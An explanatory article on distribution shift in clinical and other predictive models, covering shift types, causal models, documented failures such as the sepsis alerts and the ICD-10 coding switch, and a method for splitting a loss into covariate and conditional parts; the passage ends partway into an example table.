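# Distribution shift from changes in policy, tooling, population and sensors, and how to stress-test causal models against it

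## What an environment, a shift and a causal model are

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictive model learned from and the data it receives in use. A hospital's model for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a bank's model for loan default and a streaming company's model of which customers will leave all learn from past records. Those records depend on the rules, software and instruments in use when they were made, and on the population they cover. When any of these changes, the patterns in new records can change too, but the model still applies the old ones. Some researchers propose causal models as a remedy, reasoning that a model built on the causes of an outcome should lose less accuracy when conditions change than one built on whatever happens to accompany that outcome. Stress-testing this proposal means deliberately changing the conditions, or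 finding places where they already differ, and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

A predictive model takes inputs X, such as age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction of an outcome Y, such as a stroke within ten years. Statisticians treat records of X and Y as draws from a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination. Developers usually split their records into a training set to fit the model, a validation set to check whether it has memorised the training examples, and a held-out test set to score the finished model. All three sets come from the same P(X,Y), so the test score estimates how well the model will do on further draws from that distribution. This estimate can become unreliable. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) warn in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that developers who reuse a test set over many rounds of work let information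 from it leak into training.

On its own, a model's held-out score does not show how well the model will do on any other distribution. Suppose a model is right on 95% of held-out cases, and a second hospital has identical patients but every yes-or-no label is reversed. The model would be right on 5% of cases there, and checking the inputs would reveal nothing odd. Real hospitals do not differ in this way, but ruling the case out requires an assumption about how they differ. Castro and colleagues write that if the differences have no limits, learning from the training set is "arguably pointless".

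An environment is a setting whose data come from one joint distribution. It can be a hospital, a state, a year, a device or a combination of these, such as one hospital in one year. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) numbers its environments but assigns them no probabilities, since it is seldom useful to ask how probable "after COVID-19" was.

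### Four types of shift

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses to sort the types of shift:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and P(X|Y) the probability of the inputs given the outcome.

In a *covariate shift*, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a clinic with older patients uses a model trained on younger ones. A 70-year-old with a given blood pressure has the same risk in both populations, but the clinic sees many more 70-year-olds. The model can still do badly there. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) explains that fitting to limited data may favour a simple function that suits the region where the training inputs were dense, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

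In a *label shift*, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, flu causes fever as often in July as in January, but fewer people have flu in July. Suppose that in both months 70% of a clinic's flu patients and 10% of its other patients arrive with a fever. If 20% of patients have flu in January, the chance that a feverish patient has it is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.08), or 64%. If 2% have it in July, the chance is 0.014/(0.014 + 0.098), or about 13%. So a label shift generally also changes P(Y|X).

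A *conditional shift* is a change in P(Y|X). For example, the same house, with the same rooms on the same street, sells for more than it did five years ago. Many authors call this concept shift or concept drift, and some also require P(X) to stay the same. However, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) uses "conditional shift" for a change in P(X|Y). A change in P(Y|X) harms a model most directly, because P(Y|X) is what the model estimates.

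A *measurement shift* is a change in how the true state L is recorded as the inputs X. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) writes the record as X = m_E(L), where m_E is the measuring process in environment E. If the record depends only on the true state, the full distribution is P(L,Y) · P(X|L), and a measurement shift changes only P(X|L). For example, if a thermometer starts reading half a degree high, a recorded 38.0 now means 37.5, but patients' true temperatures and their relation to flu haven't changed. In the recorded data alone, the relation between temperature and flu does change, which looks like a conditional shift. Unlike a conditional shift, it can be repaired by recovering the old readings, without relearning how temperature relates to flu.

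Real changes often combine several of these types, and Butler and colleagues consider combinations the normal case in healthcare.

### Four sources of change

The types above describe distributions, while a source of change is something that happened in the world. The four sources that matter here are policy, tooling, population and sensors.

A policy change alters a rule or practice that people follow, such as a treatment guideline, a payment rule or the eligibility rules for food stamps, which differ between American states. A tooling change alters the software, coding scheme or data pipeline that produces a model's inputs. A population change alters who is in the data. Hospital inpatients, for example, are usually sicker than patients who visit a family doctor, and a doctor has often chosen to refer them. A sensor change alters the instrument, as when a model trained on 3-tesla MRI scans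 receives scans from 1.5-tesla machines. The instrument can also be a person, since two observers can give the same patient different scores on the Glasgow coma scale, which measures consciousness.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups the causes differently, into technology, population and setting, and behaviour. Splitting technology into sensors and tooling is useful because a sensor affects a value when it is measured, whereas tooling can alter it long afterwards without anyone near the patient knowing. The paper's supplement cites a study of insurance claims from more than 18 million American adults around the switch from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. Recorded prevalence immediately rose or fell by more than 20% in one in six diagnostic categories, even though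 changing the codes does not change who is ill.

One source can produce several types of shift. For example, when a state raises the income limit for food stamps, households just above the old limit now qualify, so P(Y|X) changes for them. The share of recipients, P(Y), goes up. If the data cover only applicants, P(X) also changes because better-off households start to apply.

The reverse problem, in which one visible change has several possible sources, causes more trouble in practice. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a database join may have failed, so that the software could not match some users to their listening events and filled in zeros, even though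 those users are no more likely to leave than before.

The two explanations call for different handling, and Leest and colleagues measured the error that results from confusing them. They simulated both cases and estimated the model's accuracy without using new outcomes, scoring it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. One method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old records that resemble the new inputs, and so assumes a covariate shift. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the failed-join case, assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error, 0.09. A method that instead assumes the records change while the outcomes stay the same was off by 0.05 after the failed join and by 0.41 after the change in behaviour. The same ambiguity arises in medical imaging, where a change in image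 characteristics and a change in disease prevalence can move a model's outputs in similar ways, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024).

### A structural causal model of three variables

Separating such cases requires a description of how the data come about. Butler and colleagues use a small example in which smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and lung cancer causes weight loss:

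smoking → lung cancer → weight loss

An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value would change the chances of B, with everything else held constant. A structural causal model turns the drawing into equations, one for each variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

- smoking = N₁
- cancer = f(smoking, N₂)
- weight loss = g(cancer, N₃)

The noise terms stand for everything else that affects the variables, and the basic model assumes they are independent of one another. Each equation together with its noise is a mechanism. Written as probabilities, the mechanisms are P(smoking), P(cancer | smoking) and P(weight loss | cancer), and their product is the joint distribution.

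An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. A fully effective tobacco ban replaces the equation for smoking with "smoking = 0", which reduces cancer through the unchanged equation for cancer. A diet replaces the equation for weight loss and has no effect on cancer. This difference can't be seen from correlations, because smoking and weight loss are both correlated with cancer. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that with only two variables, an analyst can't tell from the data which causes the other without making assumptions about the form of the equations.

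Smoking is therefore a causal parent of cancer, and weight loss is an anticausal feature, meaning an input that is an effect of the outcome. For images, Castro and colleagues suggest that the picture causes the label if digitally editing the picture beforehand could have changed the label. A picture therefore causes a radiologist's outline of a tumour, because editing the picture could change the outline. Predicting a biopsy result from a photograph of the skin is anticausal, because editing the photograph would not change the result.

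A causal predictor of lung cancer would use smoking alone, while an all-feature predictor would also use weight loss. To compare them with made-up figures, suppose 20% of people smoke, 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer, and weight loss occurs in 60% of people with the cancer and 5% of people without it. Bayes' rule gives the true risk of cancer in each group. Each later row of the table changes one thing from the first row.

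| Environment | Smokers | People with recorded weight loss | Smokers with recorded weight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 26% | 57% |
| Half the population smokes (population) | 10% | 41% | 57% |
| Earlier treatment halves weight loss among the sick (policy) | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| Faulty scales report weight loss in a tenth of people who had none (sensor) | 10% | 11% | 33% |
| Smokers' risk of cancer halves | 5% | 18% | 39% |

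A model fitted in the original environment keeps predicting the risks in the first row. The causal predictor's 10% stays correct in the next three rows but is twice the true risk in the last, where the mechanism for cancer has changed. The all-feature predictor goes wrong under the new treatment and the faulty scales, but not when more people smoke, because it already takes smoking into account. It is also much more accurate in the original environment, where a smoker who is losing weight has a 57% risk and the causal predictor gives 10%. Much of the dispute over causal predictors is about whether their stability is worth this loss of accuracy.

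The steady column is by construction, because the first three changes don't alter P(cancer | smoking). Real changes may alter it. Butler and colleagues consider a policy of screening more people for lung cancer, which catches the disease earlier and so reduces weight loss. They draw a single arrow from the policy, to weight loss, which is right if the outcome is the cancer itself. But if the recorded outcome is a diagnosis, wider screening also finds cancers that would have gone unrecorded, so the policy needs a second arrow to the outcome and the causal predictor is no longer safe.

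A hidden confounder disturbs the picture in another way. This is an unrecorded variable U that influences both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose people in dusty trades smoke more, and the dust also causes lung cancer. The risk among smokers is then an average over the two kinds of workplace:

P(cancer | smoking) = Σ P(cancer | smoking, U) · P(U | smoking)

If the dusty workplaces close, this risk falls, although tobacco and dust are no less harmful. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) show that a change in P(U) can alter P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all at once. In their simulation, the outcome rose with the input within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data sloped downwards.

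### Three things called causal models

The phrase "causal model" covers three different objects, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

One is the causal predictor, which is meant for prediction. To test it, we compare its error with that of an all-feature predictor in environments that were not used to fit the causal predictor.

Another is an estimate of the effect of an action. The usual quantity is the average treatment effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the action and Y(0) the outcome without it. Good prediction does not establish such an effect. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the number of storks helps to predict the human birth rate, but breeding storks would not raise it. Restricting the inputs to true causes is not enough either. In the made-up figures, the cancer rate is nine percentage points higher among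 smokers than non-smokers, but if dusty trades account for part of that gap, preventing people from smoking would lower their rate by less than nine points. An effect estimate has to be tested against a randomised trial or, failing that, against the outcomes that follow when somebody takes the action.

The remaining object is a causal account of how a whole system works. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes diagrams that connect customers' behaviour, the pipeline that records it, the model and the business decisions that follow, so that engineers can trace a shift back to its source. Such a map can have every arrow right without predicting anyone's behaviour or quantifying any effect. The test is to break a known part of the system, such as a database join, and see whether engineers can use the map to find that part.

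## How changes of policy, tooling, population and sensors have broken models in use

In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a model that warned staff of possible sepsis, because it was producing too many false alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, by Finlayson and colleagues, opens with this episode and lists more than a dozen other changes that have damaged a medical model or could damage one. In some of the underlying studies, researchers tested a model on later patients or at a second hospital. In others, they only measured a change in the data, and Finlayson and colleagues inferred that it would make a model perform worse. In at least two cases, the original study contradicts their summary. Michigan's is the only case below in which a hospital stopped using a model.

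### Payment rules and heart drugs

American hospitals bill by diagnosis code. Sepsis got its own codes in October 2002, and a year later the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services told hospitals how to use them. In October 2007 the agency began to tie payments to how ill each patient was, and payments rose more for sepsis than for any other diagnosis group. *Impact of Policies on the Rise in Sepsis Incidence, 2000-2010* (Gohil, Cao and colleagues, 2016) uses diagnosis codes from more than 31 million hospital patients in California. Over the decade, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold and those of milder sepsis doubled, while the overall admission rate stayed the same.

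This took ten years, although Finlayson and colleagues write that it happened "effectively overnight". Gohil and colleagues fitted a straight line to the monthly rates in each policy period and looked for jumps between the lines. The rate of severe sepsis jumped by about 4 cases per 1,000 admissions when the coding guidance came out. It did not jump when the payment system changed, although the rate of cases already present on arrival began to rise more steeply. In December 2010, hospitals recorded 59.9 severe cases per 1,000 admissions, compared with the 26.7 they would have recorded if the trend from before October 2003 had continued.

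Much of the extra sepsis was probably relabelled infection. Pneumonia fell from 3.7% to 2.7% of main diagnoses while sepsis rose from 1.1% to 4.0%. A smaller share of sepsis patients died, as we would expect if hospitals had started to count milder cases. In *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome*, coded sepsis rose by 9.7% a year, but the rate of patients who had signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, over several days barely changed. Gohil and colleagues do not attribute the whole rise to policy, since doctors were also campaigning for earlier recognition of sepsis. In England, which has different payment rules, admissions coded as sepsis rose 7.5-fold between 1998 and 2023, according to *Rising rates of sepsis in England* (2025).

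The shift was in the probability that a patient in a given condition receives the code. A model trained to predict the code from 2002 records would predict too few sepsis codes in 2010, even if it recognised the illness as well as before. Gohil and colleagues did not test a model, so the size of the error is unknown. Restricting the inputs to causes of sepsis would not have prevented the error, because the payment rule acts directly on the recorded outcome, as wider screening does on recorded lung cancer.

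The other policy example concerns statins, which lower cholesterol. English guidelines recommend them for people whose ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke is at least 10%, and doctors estimate that risk with QRISK, a score based on age, smoking, blood pressure and other items in the patient's record. As more people take statins, fewer people with the same inputs should fall ill, so an old score should overestimate risk. Finlayson and colleagues cite this as an actual case. Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, found that predictions did run too high, but they ruled out statins as the main reason.

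Researchers fitted a model with QRISK's inputs to patients who entered the records before 2010 and applied it to about 800,000 who entered later. The later patients were younger and healthier, and the model still predicted too much disease after it adjusted for this. Adding the date of entry as an input removed most of the excess and lowered the average predicted five-year risk from 1.28% to 0.83% among women and from 1.91% to 1.27% among men.

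To find out whether statins explained this fall of about a third, Pate and colleagues used a marginal structural model. This method weights patients so that, among people who start out alike, taking up a statin no longer depends on how their health develops. They then used the reweighted data to estimate the risk if nobody took statins. If statins had caused the decline, it should have disappeared from that estimate, but it hardly changed. The reduction was 33.2% for women (35.7% without the weights) and 32.7% for men (33.3% without). A rougher calculation supports this result, because only 1% to 2% of patients started statins each year and the drugs cut risk by 20% to 30%, an effect far too small to lower the average by a third.

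Blood-pressure drugs, healthier habits and changes in record-keeping are all possible explanations. Unless record-keeping accounts for it, this is a real example of the last row of the smoking table, where the mechanism behind the outcome changed. QRISK's predictions became inaccurate even though its inputs include smoking and blood pressure, which are about as well established as causes can be. However, QRISK was not designed as a causal predictor, and some of its other inputs, such as the deprivation of a patient's neighbourhood, may only be correlated with the causes. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019), an earlier paper by the same group, estimated that allowing for the trend would move 62% of the women and 51% of the men who were at or above the 10% treatment threshold in 2016 below it. That could affect almost 4 million people in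 England.

### New codes and new record software

When American healthcare moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, the number of diagnosis codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486. Only 5% of the old codes have an exact counterpart in ICD-10. Few models use so many codes directly, so software first sorts them into broader categories. Finlayson and colleagues took their figures on the switch from *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020), which tracked three such sorting systems in insurance claims.

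In two of the three systems, about one category in six jumped by 20% or more. The jumps occurred in 20 of 127 categories in the system that the US Department of Health and Human Services uses to divide money among insurers, and in 46 of 282 in the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's system. None of the 19 broad chapters in the World Health Organization's system jumped that much.

Recorded heart attacks rose by 131% in the department's system at the switch to ICD-10 but hardly changed in the agency's, because the agency's software already counted non-ST-elevation infarction as a heart attack and the department's began to do so only in 2015. Two developers with the same claims could therefore have seen heart attacks more than double or hardly change, depending on which software sorted the claims. Diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92% in the department's system, largely because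 ICD-10 has single codes that link a complication to diabetes, whereas a doctor using ICD-9 might have entered the two separately.

Ellis and colleagues examined the data but did not test a predictive model. The switch to ICD-10-CM also did not disrupt every field of medicine. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2019) compared monthly diagnosis rates in ten health systems for a year before and a year after the switch. Rates stayed comparable in seven of eight categories, but fell markedly for psychosis outside the schizophrenia spectrum.

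The best evidence of how a tooling change affects predictions comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In 2008 its intensive care units replaced their record software, CareVue, with MetaVision. Heart rate, which was item 211 in CareVue, became item 220045 in MetaVision. Researchers use the hospital's records through a public database, MIMIC-III, but its curators scramble the dates to protect patients. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues got permission to see the true years. They trained models to use records from a patient's first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care.

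They scored the models by AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For each test year they retrained the models on all earlier years, once with the 181 measurements as the software stored them and once after using expert knowledge to merge these into 68 clinical measures. For example, items 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate". The table gives the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year.

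| Model | Fall with stored items | Fall with merged measures |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that allows for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Most of the damage came from a measurement shift, and mapping the new readings onto the old ones reversed much of it. Repairs that took less work helped less. Software that grouped items by matching their names to a medical dictionary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. Yearly retraining on the stored items did not restore most of the models quickly either. Only GRU-D began to improve, after about two years of data from the new system.

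A causal predictor would have failed in the same way, because it would also have read heart rate from item 211, which was empty. Nestor and colleagues observe that two existing causal methods for handling shift do not translate between record systems, and they regard their own repair as a complement to them.

No hospital was using these models, so the case is a reconstruction of what would have happened. It also shows how ordinary testing can hide such a failure. When Nestor and colleagues shuffled all the years together before splitting the data, as most users of MIMIC-III have to, the random forest scored 0.82 on the stored items, compared with an average of 0.76 on future years. With the merged measures, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.85.

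### Different patients

The Michigan sepsis model came from Epic Systems, a large maker of hospital record software. Finlayson and colleagues attribute its failure to COVID-19, which they believe changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. As in the flu example, a fever becomes weaker evidence of a bacterial infection once many feverish patients have something else.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with alerts in the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Over the same period, the hospitals cancelled planned operations and the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. If the number of daily alerts had stayed at 953, the share would have risen to only 14%, so the fall in patients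 can explain a little under half of the rise. The rest reflects a 43% increase in daily alerts, to 1,363.

Those extra alerts may have been correct. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, and a model that flags very sick people should raise more alerts when more of them arrive. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their counts are consistent with either a conditional shift that broke the model or a covariate shift under which it still worked. They add that even accurate alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infection.

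The model also performed poorly before the pandemic. In almost 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan during 2018 and 2019, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, reports that only 12% of its alerts were correct. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* conflates these errors with the shutdown of April 2020, but the pandemic cannot have caused errors that came before it.

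Populations and practices also drift without a crisis, usually with less damage. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, about 11 of whom would develop sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in 2008 to 2010.

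Moving a model to another hospital can change the patients, their care and the record software all at once. Norgeot, Glicksberg and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of a Deep Learning Model Based on Electronic Health Record Data*, trained a neural network at a university clinic in San Francisco to predict whether a patient's rheumatoid arthritis would be under control at the next visit. Its AUROC was 0.91 on 116 patients from that clinic and 0.74 on 117 patients at the city's safety-net hospital, which mainly serves people with little money or insurance. White patients made up 51% of those at the university clinic and 12% of those at the safety-net hospital. Doctors at the university clinic scored the disease every 100 days and prescribed the costlier biologic drugs to 63% of patients, compared with every 180 days and 29% at the safety-net hospital. The two hospitals also used different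 record software.

A model trained on the safety-net hospital's own patients did worse still, with an AUROC of 0.62, but it had only 125 patients to learn from. Training the university's model further on those patients did not improve it, so the imported model was the best available despite the shift. The low local score also leaves open whether any model could have reached 0.91 there, with half as many visits to learn from. If none could, some of the fall from 0.91 to 0.74 reflects thinner records and would remain even if the model had learned the right relations.

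Which factor moves depends on how people come to be in the data. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, illustrate this with a simulated scan. The task is to estimate the size of a tumour, Y, from an image measurement, X, which also depends on the dose of contrast dye, M:

X = Y + M + noise

If a study discards poor images, selection depends only on the images, X, which causes a covariate shift. If the study instead tends to leave out patients who had a low dose of dye, its images are brighter for a given tumour, and a model fitted to them will underestimate tumours in patients who had less dye. Dockès and colleagues also tested a shift in age alone on real data, predicting who smokes among participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Models trained on younger people did worse on older ones. Removing the influence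 of age from the inputs, a common attempted fix, made the predictions worse in every combination.

Google Flu Trends, which estimated the amount of flu in the United States from people's web searches, is a well-known failure outside the clinic. Finlayson and colleagues report that it relied too heavily on the season, increasingly overestimated flu over the years, and completely missed the H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter pattern.

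### Scanners, blood tests and ink

Sensor changes allow cleaner experiments than the cases so far, because researchers can measure the same person twice. Surgeons often draw on the skin around a mole before removing it. Finlayson and colleagues cite a test of a commercial melanoma detector on the same moles before and after somebody marked them. The detector's specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly classified as harmless, differed by up to 40%, and the marks must account for the difference. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that the ink led the detector to rate benign moles as more suspicious. Finlayson and colleagues rightly class this as a change in clinical practice, since the camera stayed the same, but its effect on the model was a measurement shift.

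Newer blood tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, detect much smaller amounts than older ones. In the trial behind *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome*, researchers ran the old and new tests on the same blood from 48,282 patients. The new test found heart-muscle damage in 1,771 people whose old test results were normal, who made up 17% of all those with damage. Only a third of them had had a classic heart attack, which begins in a coronary artery.

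A model trained on results from the old troponin test would have learned that detectable troponin nearly always means a heart attack, which stops being true when the laboratory switches to the new high-sensitivity test. The outcome also shifts, because doctors use troponin to diagnose heart attacks. *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin and the Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* reports that the new test raised diagnoses of classic heart attacks by 11% and of chronic heart-muscle injury by 43%. The evidence covers the effects on patients and diagnoses, so the damage to a predictive model is an inference.

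The evidence on X-ray machines is less direct than Finlayson and colleagues suggest. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on 17,587 X-rays to find hip fractures. Its AUROC on an ordinary test set was 0.78. They then assembled test sets in which the patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike. The AUROC was 0.76 after matching on age and sex, and 0.67 after also matching on weight, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, no better than guessing, when they also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the request.

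The network had evidently learned little about fractures and much about the circumstances in which hospitals X-ray people who have them. A model given only the hospital variables, with no image, still scored 0.89. A network could also identify the scanner model from the image without error. But the matching removed many associations at once, so the result doesn't show how much the scanner contributed. Nobody replaced a scanner, but experiments that simulate a new one can isolate its effect.

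Reliance on circumstances is also avoidable. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the comparison with another group's hip-fracture model, which scored 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer variables to match on, which made the test after matching easier to pass, but the score still suggests that the model relied little on the variables they did match.

### Models that change what they predict

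In all these cases the change came from outside the model. A model can also cause a shift through its own use, because people act on its predictions. Let A stand for treatment. The outcome that appears in the records is then an average over treated and untreated patients:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, A) · P(A|X)

A model that guides treatment changes P(A|X), and thereby P(Y|X), even if the disease and the drug work as before. Suppose a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease is 12% without statins, and statins cut it by a quarter. A score fitted to untreated people gives 12%, which is over the 10% threshold for treatment, so the doctor prescribes a statin. Among patients like this one, 9% now fall ill. The developers see that the score predicts too much disease, so they refit it to the new records. The new score gives 9%, which puts the next such patient under the threshold. That patient gets no statin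 and has a 12% risk again.

Pate and colleagues examined statins closely because, if the drugs had caused the decline in heart disease, correcting the score for the decline would have taken treatment away from people who needed it. They propose predicting the risk a patient would have without treatment, E[Y(0)|X], which is what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to prescribe. They argue that estimating this risk should perhaps be standard whenever patients start treatment during a study. The estimate is reliable only if its assumptions hold, chiefly that the records contain everything that influences both who gets statins and who falls ill. This case for causal modelling rests on the doctor's need to know the effect of an action, and doesn't assume that causal relations are more stable.

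Sepsis alerts are open to the same problem. The review of intensive care models describes TREWS, a system evaluated over more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so part of that gap may reflect differences between the patients. But if any of it is due to the alerts, the records now include high-risk patients who survived because of them, and a later model trained on those records will underestimate how dangerous their symptoms are.

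Changes in how doctors order tests can also shift a model's inputs. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study of hospital laboratory tests in which, for 68% of the tests associated with death, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. Doctors order tests when they are worried about a patient, so models learn to use the orders as a sign of risk. If an alert then prompts doctors to order more tests, those orders can raise the patient's score again even if the patient's condition hasn't changed. Finlayson and colleagues warn that risk scores can also rise throughout a hospital when it adopts a standard set of tests for every patient.

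A model's users can also change their behaviour. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms seemed to help radiologists in preliminary studies. Finlayson and colleagues cite some later analyses that found radiologists performed worse with it, and they attribute this to over-reliance. Testing the software alone would have missed the problem, because the fault was in how radiologists read the images with its help.

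### How common such failures are, and what causes them

Case reports can't show how often models fail, because researchers have more reason to write up a model that broke than one that kept working. Some failures are also easier to notice than others. Nurses at Michigan complained because alerts kept interrupting them, but they would have been less likely to notice if the model had begun to miss patients.

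*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, by Ji, Alaa and Sontag, comes closest to giving a base rate. It covers 242 health outcomes between 2015 and 2020 in 1,010 prediction tasks, each pairing an outcome with a point in time. For each task, the study tested whether a model built on earlier data was still the best one. In the population as a whole, it no longer was in 9.7% of tasks. In 93.0% of tasks, the test found a shift in at least one subgroup of patients. Average performance can therefore look steady while predictions for some patients get worse. These figures count any detectable shift, however small its practical effect, so they don't mean that one model in ten breaks. The claims data also contain no scans or vital signs.

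It is harder to establish why models lose accuracy than how often they do. At the San Francisco safety-net hospital, the patients, drugs, timing of visits and software all differed at once, and the two AUROC scores don't show how much each contributed to the loss. At Michigan, the virus arrived in the same weeks that the hospital cancelled surgeries. Treatments and patients were also changing during the Boston software switch, which may be why merging the measurements did not remove the whole fall in accuracy. The ink and troponin comparisons avoid this problem because the moles and the blood samples stayed the same. When other conditions can't be held constant, working out how much each change contributed requires data from several environments and assumptions about which mechanisms differ between them.

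## Measuring shift with data from several environments

An analyst with records from two environments can start by testing whether their distributions differ. A two-sample test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one in the data if both sets of records came from the same distribution. Suppose the age field is blank in 50 of 1,000 records in March and in 90 of 1,000 in April. If the distribution had not changed, a gap at least that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons, so the analyst would conclude that the distribution changed.

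Tests on single columns miss changes in how the columns are related. A clinic might see as many smokers and as many old people as before, but now most of the smokers are old. To detect such changes, analysts pool the records, label each one with its environment, and train a classifier to predict the label from the inputs. An AUROC near 0.5 on held-out records means that the classifier can't distinguish the environments, and an AUROC near 1 means that the environments hardly overlap. The variables the classifier relies on most suggest what changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a classifier to distinguish people aged 25 or under from the general population, and the variable it relied on most was, as expected, age.

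Neither check shows whether the shift harms a model. Call the old environment P and the new one Q, and let R(x) be the model's average loss, or error, on cases with inputs x. Under a covariate shift, the overall loss changes by

Σ R(x) · [Q(x) − P(x)]

This is zero if the model is equally accurate on all inputs, and negative if the new environment has more of the easy cases. A conditional shift can also reduce a model's error. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) show this in *Why did the Model Fail?* for a model that predicts Y as φX when the true slope is θ. A change in θ raises the squared error only if it moves θ further from φ. If the model's slope was already too steep and the true slope then steepens toward it, the predictions improve.

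The size of a shift is also a poor guide to how much it harms a model. Leest and colleagues simulated twelve weeks of faults in the music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. In week 6, the software failed to match a large share of users to their profiles, but fixing this would have improved the model little. A wrong lookup table for payment types did more harm. In week 12, updating stale listening data would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have caught fewer of the subscribers who left, even though it would also have raised fewer false alarms.

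A shift can also do harm even though no test on the inputs can detect it. This happens when P(Y|X) changes but P(X) doesn't, as in the imaginary hospital with reversed labels.

### Splitting a loss into covariate and conditional parts

With outcomes from both environments, an analyst can measure the harm directly and ask how much of it comes from each type of shift. Cai and colleagues designed their method for a new environment with enough labelled records to score a model but too few to train one.

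The natural approach is to compare the model's loss in the two environments for the same inputs. Write R_P(x) for the average loss at x in the old environment and R_Q(x) for the average loss at x in the new one. The trouble is that R_P(x) has no value where x never occurs in the old environment, and R_Q(x) has none where x never occurs in the new one. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the losses on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

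S(x) ∝ P(x) · Q(x) / [P(x) + Q(x)]

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". If E_S[R_P] stands for the average of R_P over inputs drawn from S, and so on, the change in loss is

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] =

- (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]), *harder familiar inputs*
- plus (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]), *changed relation*
- plus (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]), *newer inputs*

E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q] cancel in the sum because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the part due to the changed relation is a conditional shift. The other two parts come from covariate shift. One arises because the inputs that both environments share are harder than the old environment's usual ones, and the other because the new environment contains inputs that were rare or absent before.

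A made-up case with two age groups shows the arithmetic.

| Age | Share in old environment | Share in new environment | Share in S | Error in old environment | Error in new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
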